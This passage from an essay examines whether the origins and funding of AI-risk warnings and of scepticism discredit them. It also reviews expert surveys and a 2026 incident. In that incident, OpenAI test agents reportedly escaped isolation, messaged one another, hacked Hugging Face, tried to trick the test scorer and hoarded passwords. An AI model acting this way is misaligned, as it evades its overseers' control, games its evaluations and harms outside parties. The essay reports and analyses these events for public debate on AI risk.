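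Alexander also argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers and two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, began campaigning about AI risk the same year. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025, has accepted grants from EA donors, but he changed his mind two years before founding it, so the grants can't be the reason.

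Some employees risked or gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares, and thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. The Free Press Journal reports two more departures from Google DeepMind's safety teams that September. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, mostly through social pressure. He argues that a firm using the danger as advertising would encourage such talk. That is a reasonable inference, though it might want only its chief executive to deliver the message.

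People who leave AI companies to warn about the technology can find work in AI safety. One of the DeepMind researchers had joined METR, and Coefficient Giving is offering to fund employees of AI companies who want to start safety projects. They lose less than a whistleblower at a cigarette company would have lost in 1960, when nobody was recruiting former tobacco chemists to study lung cancer. But a nonprofit can't match shares in a company that is about to go public, so resigning to warn people is still a statement against interest.

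### The family tree

The third argument is about ideas. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the word TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have more specific hopes about immortality, superhuman machines or a future in space. Rationalists are an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

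Torres and Gebru published the full argument in 2024. They trace these movements to the British and American eugenicists of the twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres and Gebru argue that the same ideals now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task. They also argue that developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held responsible for harm. On this account, people who want to build such a system and people who are terrified of it belong to the same intellectual tradition.

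An idea's disreputable origins are not enough to discredit it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two of the leading British eugenicists, also founded much of modern statistics, and doctors used methods developed from theirs to show that smoking causes lung cancer. People could check the statistics without sharing Galton's views on eugenics.

The ancestry of these warnings is more relevant to the values behind them than to how likely an AI system is to resist its operators. Someone who counts trillions of future lives will put preventing extinction ahead of fighting malaria even if extinction is unlikely, and a reader who rejects that way of counting can reject the priority. But a longtermist and a eugenicist would have to settle the question of likelihood in the same way as anyone else. Torres and Gebru also argue, without relying on ancestry, that engineers can test a system built for a definite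 purpose but can't test an undefined system that is supposed to do everything.

Other critics on the left treat the ideas as a cover for wealth. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* says EA gives rich people moral permission to get richer, and cites Bankman-Fried's admissions after his company collapsed. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement a dangerous cult and warns that Anthropic's listing will bring it billions of dollars. Trump's officials also attack EA, but they and the critics on the left have not independently reached the same conclusion. The officials want to build AI faster, while Gebru and Torres think nobody should try to build a general intelligence at all.

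### Believers or cynics

The philanthropic and corporate versions of the argument attribute opposite motives to the people behind the warnings. Sacks describes donors who really fear AI and spend their fortunes trying to restrain it, while Kayser-Bril describes executives who want the industry to prosper and use fear as a tool. Erickson makes both charges in the same broadcast, calling the panic a commercial manoeuvre by Anthropic and the creed of a "utilitarian cult".

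A coalition can include both sincere believers and people who stand to profit. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competitors. But a critic who uses this idea has to say which warners are which, and evidence against one charge tends to support the other. Alexander's best proof that Amodei isn't a cynic is the 2013 debate, which places him among the early AI safety enthusiasts whom the maps are meant to expose.

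Money has also tied the two groups together. According to Scribner, the philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Smith cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic would create $370 billion in new charitable assets if they listed their shares, and he expects Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to distribute a large part of that. Safety groups would then depend partly on the value of AI companies' shares. If donors' fear of AI biases these groups today, that bias should weaken or even reverse, because a successful campaign to slow the companies down would shrink the groups' grants.

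### Asking the first three tests

The first test is whether a claim rests on someone's word. An Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction does, because nobody can repeat the calculation, so his friends, employer and philosophy all affect how much weight it deserves. By contrast, both companies acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, and the dispute is about what it means. Critics who use the forecasts' origin to discredit them often write as if they had also dealt with the break-in.

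The second test is whether the source would have made the same claim if the claim were false. A group that donors founded because they feared AI quite possibly would, so its general statements of alarm are only weak evidence. Executives are harder to judge. They would call their products powerful in any case, but companies don't usually announce that a harmless product may kill everyone, and Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. He takes the AI executives' warnings as a sign of a radically new strategy. The executives could equally be sincere, and there are too few comparable companies to say which is more likely. A former employee who has given up shares has less reason to raise a false alarm than either the executives or the donor-founded group.

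The third test is whether people without the interest agree. Company shares can't explain Bengio's warnings, and grants from EA donors can't explain why Hinton left Google. To explain all the warnings, critics need a different motive for each group, which starts to weaken their case.

But those who warn of catastrophe can't simply count names either, because Musk, Altman and Amodei seem to have reached their conclusion by much the same route. Musk and Altman both publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger, at about the time they gave their early warnings. Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky, who was already debating Amodei. Hinton reached the conclusion by a different route. He had worked on neural networks for decades without much fear of them, and said in 2023 that the abilities of the latest language models had changed his mind.

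## What are the arguments from origin against those who dismiss AI risk?

People who worry about AI also make arguments from origin, mostly about industry money. They say technology companies have the same reason to encourage doubt about AI risk as cigarette companies had to encourage doubt that smoking causes cancer. Some of their evidence is good, but a lot of it concerns people who aren't AI risk sceptics.

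### A prediction from 2018

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence as cigarette makers had used scepticism about cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to improve understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people voice for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. His think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarised the work in its *October Newsletter*, reporting "small hints" of politicised scepticism and the potential for much more if governments seriously considered regulating AI.

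Some of the hints concerned university funding. AI researchers had lost money before when grand predictions failed, as in 1973, when a critical report led Britain's science research council to slash its support. They therefore had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence. Other hints concerned executives such as Mark Zuckerberg, who had dismissed the danger and whose company would have to obey any new rules. But Baum found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks. One prominent sceptic had quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom with Donald Trump, then apologised.

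Baum thought the tobacco strategy might work even better for AI. The people who know most about the technology are the ones who build it, as if tobacco companies' agronomists had done the research on lung cancer. Many academics without industry ties also doubted that superintelligence was possible, so a company would have plenty of sincere doubters to promote. He also foresaw that companies might do the opposite and express concern about AI to look responsible and avoid regulation. Critics have since accused the industry of both tactics.

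### Who has paid the computer scientists

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how much technology companies' money reaches universities. They named their study after Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris covertly looked for European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco who might testify for the industry. They searched the websites and published CVs of the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many professors did not publish enough information to classify.

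| | All 267 professors | The 49 who had published on AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Had received a grant or award from a company: yes / no / unknown | 77 / 72 / 118 | 19 / 14 / 16 |
| Share of those with known funding | 52% | 58% |
| Possible share of the whole group | 29–73% | 39–71% |
| Had any financial tie, including student funding or a past job: yes / no / unknown | 125 / 23 / 119 | 32 / 1 / 16 |
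| Share of those with known ties | 84% | 97% |
| Possible share of the whole group | 47–91% | 65–98% |

The bottom of each range is the share if none of the unclassified professors had taken company money, and the top is the share if all of them had. Even the lowest figures show that such ties are common. But the definition is very broad, since a single internship counts as a tie for life. Abdalla and Abdalla say they don't mean that a student fellowship would consciously bias a professor ten years later. They also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI's effects on society, and found that 10 of 17 articles had at least one author with a tie.

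The study's more serious limitation is that it did not compare the professors' conclusions. Most of the reviewers Barnes and Bero studied had no tobacco ties, so the pair could show that those with ties reached different verdicts on passive smoking. Among the ethics professors whose ties are known, only one had none, which leaves hardly anyone to compare the others with. The professors' papers were also about ethics and fairness, not human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for Google until 2023, would count as tied to industry, and so would many of the people who think he is wrong.

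Google has used the same kind of argument in its own defence. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that the company questioned a critical group's research on it because the group had taken money from Oracle, a rival.

### Calls for more evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, arguing partly that there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting the standard of evidence this high can be a way to delay regulation.

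They invite readers to guess who wrote each of three statements asking for more evidence before anyone acts. A cancer doctor made the first, about tobacco, to Congress in 1965. The second comes from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and the third from a 1990 climate paper by Fred Singer. The statements are hard to tell apart, but their wording alone can't show whether they are wrong. The doctor was wrong because several independent kinds of evidence had already linked smoking to cancer. The same words would be sensible advice about a danger that nobody had yet shown to exist.

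Casper and colleagues make a better argument by separating two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, while process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register a large model or report serious incidents. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, which might forbid something harmless, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. Industry could object that such reports will be used to justify stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that legislators would then be acting on what they had learned, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

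They also make a social-origin argument. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers in 2024, asked for strong evidence of a risk before governments commit to far-reaching measures. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 had industry positions that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. A note added in October 2024 stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so it only partly answers the charge.

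The five could easily have named the companies, and readers could then have decided for themselves how much the jobs mattered. But the omission doesn't make the article wrong, and the charge doesn't apply to the other 12 authors. The article also called for a registry, incident reporting and outside testing of AI systems. Somebody who only wanted delay would have little reason to request these, though Casper and colleagues complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in them.

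Naomi Oreskes is more cautious about judging AI companies' motives than readers of *Merchants of Doubt* might expect. In March 2025 she was interviewed for *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, which is produced by the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology. One of the hosts said that when former employees raised safety concerns, OpenAI had replied that it believed in a science-based approach to AI risk. Oreskes answered that such phrases make her "a little nervous" because they can be an excuse to put off regulation, but that she would need to know who was speaking and what they meant.

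She and Conway first became suspicious of the four physicists they studied because the men were questioning work outside their own fields, and doing so in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Forbes* instead of scientific journals. These signs are of little use for AI, because much of the argument about catastrophe takes place on blogs, podcasts and X, where people who warn of it are at least as active as the sceptics, and no established field covers the whole question.

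### Political money and paid influencers

Baum did not find a political operation run by the AI industry in 2018, but the industry had one by 2026. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. *The Influence Machine* puts its contributions and commitments from AI executives and investors at more than $140 million. The super PAC has spent millions against candidates who want to regulate AI, according to Obsolete, a newsletter whose author is writing a critical book about the industry.

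Its sister organisation, the nonprofit Build American AI, paid for a social media campaign. Taylor Lorenz exposed it in *WIRED* in May, after a marketing agency offered her money to take part. Influencers could earn $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested topics. The agency looked for women who posted about family and lifestyle and had left-leaning audiences. Viewers weren't told who was paying. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called the influencer campaign deceptive.

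The concealment resembles that of the letters the tobacco industry arranged against Stanton Glantz, but the message is different. A video about China winning the race gives viewers a reason to accept the danger of AI, or to stop thinking about it, without any claim that AI is safe. Some contrarians similarly argued that climate policy would cost too much. The campaign is evidence of what the industry wants from voters, but it is almost no evidence of why a philosopher or a computer scientist might doubt AI risk.

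Two accounts on X come closer to the tobacco companies' attacks on researchers. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, connected both to Build American AI. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as someone warning about AI and replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, somebody in the industry's network invented a frightening person for the public to dislike, and people who judged AI risk by the character of those who warn of it would have been judging it partly by a fictional one.

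### How far the Exxon comparison goes

Robinson Meyer's comparison of Anthropic with Exxon in Heatmap depends on a researcher who tells his company that its product endangers humanity. Meyer also thought the politics were similar, because no agreement on AI or the climate can work without both the United States and China.

But Meyer also described two differences. Exxon's executives chose not to warn the public, whereas many people inside the AI industry, including Anthropic's leaders, are expressing concern. And the physics of warming is simple enough that Exxon's own scientists forecast it fairly accurately, while worry about AI, he wrote, relies on "a story about exponential change and runaway growth". Meyer understates the evidence, since the Hugging Face break-in happened, but he is right that nobody has a forecast of AI catastrophe comparable to Exxon's temperature forecasts.

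Because of the first difference, the most damaging part of the Exxon story does not apply to Anthropic. People are angry at Exxon because it publicly contradicted what its scientists had said in private. If Anthropic is wrong to keep building dangerous systems, it is wrong in a different way, because it tells the public about the danger.

Robson rejects the comparison. He argues that politicians, journalists and even oil executives have talked about climate change for 30 years, so any plot to hide it was a "colossal bust", and that an attempt to suppress debate about AI would also fail. He is probably right about AI, since Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within a day. But the cigarette companies never tried to stop people talking about cancer, because endless discussion suited them.

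Robson also suggests that the insiders' concern might be a sign that AI risk is real, unlike global warming, which he considers mild. This is a reasonable argument from a statement against interest. But Exxon's scientists were also insiders when they forecast substantial warming, so their forecasts should count as evidence too if the worries of Anthropic's staff do.

### What the companies say in private

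The fourth test is whether private records contradict the public statement, as they did at the tobacco companies and, to a lesser degree, at Exxon. If an AI company plays down the danger, the equivalent would be an internal report describing the danger as serious. If a company warns of catastrophe, it would be a record such as an email in which an executive admits that he doesn't believe the warnings.

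Statements from former staff mostly support the companies that warn of AI risk. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future AI systems, confirmed this within minutes. Hubinger still works there, so he speaks partly for the company in his post, while Coxon has less reason to protect its image.

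Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI support the same conclusion. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should develop it first. The email fits what Altman was writing publicly that year about the danger, and also shows that he already saw the danger as a reason to start a rival project.

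Leaks have revealed a gap between technology companies' private and public statements about harms more ordinary than AI escaping human control. Abdalla and Abdalla cite internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain topics. They also cite leaked emails showing that Facebook's staff knew that companies, including Cambridge Analytica, were breaking its rules on collecting users' data. Zuckerberg did not mention this when he apologised to Congress. Both cases resemble the tobacco companies' behaviour, though on a smaller scale.

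The widest gap between what the companies say and what they or their executives do is on regulation. Altman has often asked governments to regulate AI, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied in an open letter that Altman, their former boss, had called for regulation but opposed it once a real proposal was being considered.

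OpenAI's relationship to the super PAC Leading the Future raises a similar question. Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave the group $25 million. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, helped set the group up but says he has no part in running it. OpenAI says that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that the company has not funded or otherwise supported the group. But Obsolete reports that in June the head of Build American AI sent a journalist a text message that referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI repeated its denial. The message may have been a careless reference to Brockman's gift, and only the group's accounts could show whether it was. A strategist who works on AI policy in Washington says that congressional staff treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's anyway.

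This means that an executive's general call for regulation is weak evidence of what he would accept, and legislators would learn more by asking which bills he supports. It doesn't show that OpenAI's executives are lying about the danger. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think a particular law is badly written, or that differing state laws would let China catch up.

There may be more evidence to find. Abdalla and Abdalla note that they could not judge the technology companies' intentions without internal documents like those that lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a memo can lose them a case. If an AI company followed this advice, its files would not show whether its staff believed there were dangers. Casper and colleagues therefore want laws that require developers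 to document risks, so that future courts would have records to examine.

### Sceptics who gain nothing from the companies

Most of the sceptics Baum discussed in 2018 did not appear to be speaking for industry, and some of today's sceptics are among its fiercest critics. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, and says the company fired her. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises governments for concentrating on speculative future systems, and treats stories about superintelligence as a tool of political influence. Money from AI companies is a poor explanation for opinions like these.

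In November 2026, six researchers in philosophy and computer science published a dismissal of AI risk that no AI company would pay for. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the chance of an AI apocalypse "minuscule" but hold OpenAI fully responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. They say the company trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. They also think the race to build AI endangers the climate.

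Their argument can still be wrong. They point out that nobody can give a precise plan for building artificial general intelligence, and that progress might stall for lack of some discovery in cognitive science. These are good reasons to be uncertain about when it will arrive, but not to conclude, as they do, that any rational estimate of the danger must be tiny. A source with nothing to gain from a claim can make a weak argument for it, and the only way to find out is to read the argument.

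Sincere sceptics can also be useful to insincere people. A super PAC could pass on an honest professor's article, much as the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations passed on genuine results. Baum advised sceptics to be careful about speaking at events where somebody might use their remarks for political ends. Such caution would protect their reputations, but it seems unfair to expect them to stay silent because the wrong people agree with them.

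### Telling honest doubt from strategic doubt

Asking for evidence is ordinary scientific practice and is often reasonable in AI. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. A statistician could raise the same objection to estimates for any event that has never happened. Casper and colleagues, who quote Narayanan and Kapoor, warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group.

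One Percent Rule's *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* notes that the cigarette companies sold doubt after enough was already known, while people are arguing about AI when the technology is still changing. Contrarians could be recognized partly because they repeated objections that others had answered. Many objections to AI risk have no agreed answer yet, so that sign is harder to use and we have to rely more on other signs.

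Honest doubters of AI risk should be able to say what would change their minds. If they say that no test result or incident could persuade them, or demand a harder test each time a system passes the last one, they are no longer asking for evidence. They should also hold forecasts of benefit and harm to the same standard. Someone who dismisses predictions of catastrophe as speculation, but accepts that AI will soon cure most diseases, is adjusting the standard of proof to fit the conclusion. It is fair to ask the same questions of people who warn about AI risk, who should be able to say what would reassure them.

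The most practical sign is whether the doubter supports finding out. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that new AI rules should wait until we understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. It is sensible to want to know this. But his firm is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Casado may mean what he wrote, and his firm may have had other objections to the law, but incident reports are one of the few ways anyone could measure the marginal risk.

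## Is there settled evidence on AI risk for such arguments to defend?

The historians who exposed the tobacco companies were defending a finding that many independent researchers had already established. Someone who makes the same argument about AI has to say which finding the sceptics are denying. "AI risk" covers both claims about what AI systems have already done, which investigators can check against records, and predictions that people will lose control of AI or die because of it, which nobody can check yet.

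### What the agents did

The best-documented claim is that AI agents have attacked a company other than their developer without anyone telling them to. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing in July how well several models with reduced safeguards could break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to go online and leave messages for one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. A model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

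*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Greenblatt's shorter summary with the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

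Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested this investigation and limited it to that one week, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The investigators took no payment, but they agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards and did not check the company's own report. Some activity left no record, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), and the investigators needed other AI agents to help read the rest. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the findings on the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. METR wants outsiders to be able to trace the causes of such incidents,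 work that could take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

These limits leave much doubt about why the attack happened but very little about whether it did. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, so the company that was attacked and the company whose agents attacked it both discovered the event. Hugging Face stores other people's work, so it has no reason to invent a break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November and has strong reason to look for mistakes in its account, but his complaint is that OpenAI has told the public too little.

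### Rogue agents or a careless company

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adds that it might be the last warning we get. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this language helps the company's defence by drawing attention away from the managers who designed the test. Bonta agrees with them, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

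These accounts can both be true. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites the postman, the man is to blame, but it is still worth knowing that the dog bites.

Researchers have some evidence about why the agents cheated. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026) describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

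To test a similar idea, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and the model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations. Like the experiments in which researchers painted tar on mice, this one shows a cause producing an effect under controlled but artificial conditions. Other laboratories would have to repeat it before it could count as equally strong evidence.

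A sceptic can accept all of this. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CBS that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", yet he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero. He has an interest, since he promotes openly available AI models and Nvidia is buying his company for $12.93 billion, but that doesn't change the fact that cheating in a test is a long way from threatening humanity. However, OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This modestly supports a long-standing prediction by people who warn about AI, that systems with almost any goal would seek access and resources.

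Nobody knows how often agents behave like this. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on NBC News. If so, the company's private count was more alarming than its public one. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the case. OpenAI told reporters that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

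Eighty incidents could be a lot or a few, because AI companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and nobody can work out a rate without knowing the total.

### What AI researchers expect

No dataset measures the chance that AI will escape human control or cause human extinction, so the evidence consists of people's estimates, given in answer to different questions. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano,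 who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

They are also the people most likely to speak up. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Its staff admit they approached people they knew and that safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One of the 12, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

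AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much wider group. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

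The survey's respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of the same researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. They split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster than now (34%), at the current speed (29%) or more slowly (34%). So a researcher who gives a 10% chance of disaster does not necessarily want a slowdown.

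Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The median researcher expected an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace discusses a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". One group's estimates of extinction risk came out almost a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once and that the lower answers may be no more accurate. That is fair, but we still can't tell which answers are better.

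### The people who did not reply

Only about a tenth of those invited took part. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the previous round, had already suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not open a survey about its future. About 760 people gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower probability, to about 96%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

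Grace has good reasons to think the truth is far from either extreme. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of that round, she and her co-authors report that most groups replied at similar rates. To see whether researchers reacted to who was asking, AI Impacts sent invitations in 2022 under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The response rate hardly changed, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

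Her best evidence is that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median estimate in 2023 as everyone else, 5%. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the result, but it also raises doubt about what the number means, because thinking about a subject normally changes an expert's estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Many of these estimates may therefore be guesses by people whose expertise is in other areas.

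Comparing answers by employer would help readers who suspect industry bias. AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023, and the median in both groups was at least 5%. But "industry" is too broad to show what people at OpenAI or Anthropic think, and the survey probably under-represents them because their companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a very different answer to a nearly identical question. People attending an event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before it began. They had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains much of the gap.

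### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and later checks their accuracy. According to Portfolio, the median expert on its panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, concludes from the institute's polling that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high.

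The institute's results also need careful reading. It once reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded this after critics pointed out that the experts had been predicting what share of their fellow panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. Such a forecast of opinion is easier to score than a forecast of catastrophe, but less informative.

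*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is very different from extinction. Because participants could see the group's answers, their agreement is weaker evidence than 272 independent judgements would be.

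The nearest equivalent to the Surgeon General's report is a series of international reviews chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with experts nominated by about 30 governments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain" and said its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, experts were still divided over how likely a loss of control was.

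### How many separate sources are there?

METR and Redwood investigated the events of July together, so they count as one source on those events. AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Redwood share a donor, Coefficient Giving, which funded the first two under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy.

Grace responds to the suspicion that her survey is biased to please its funders by writing that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it paid for the $50 fees that encourage unconcerned researchers to reply. This is a decent answer to the suspicion that donors altered the results. But a donor can also influence the public by choosing which questions to fund, and a foundation worried about deepfakes might have funded a different survey. The researchers who answered don't work for Coefficient, so its money can't easily explain why half of them gave 10% or more.

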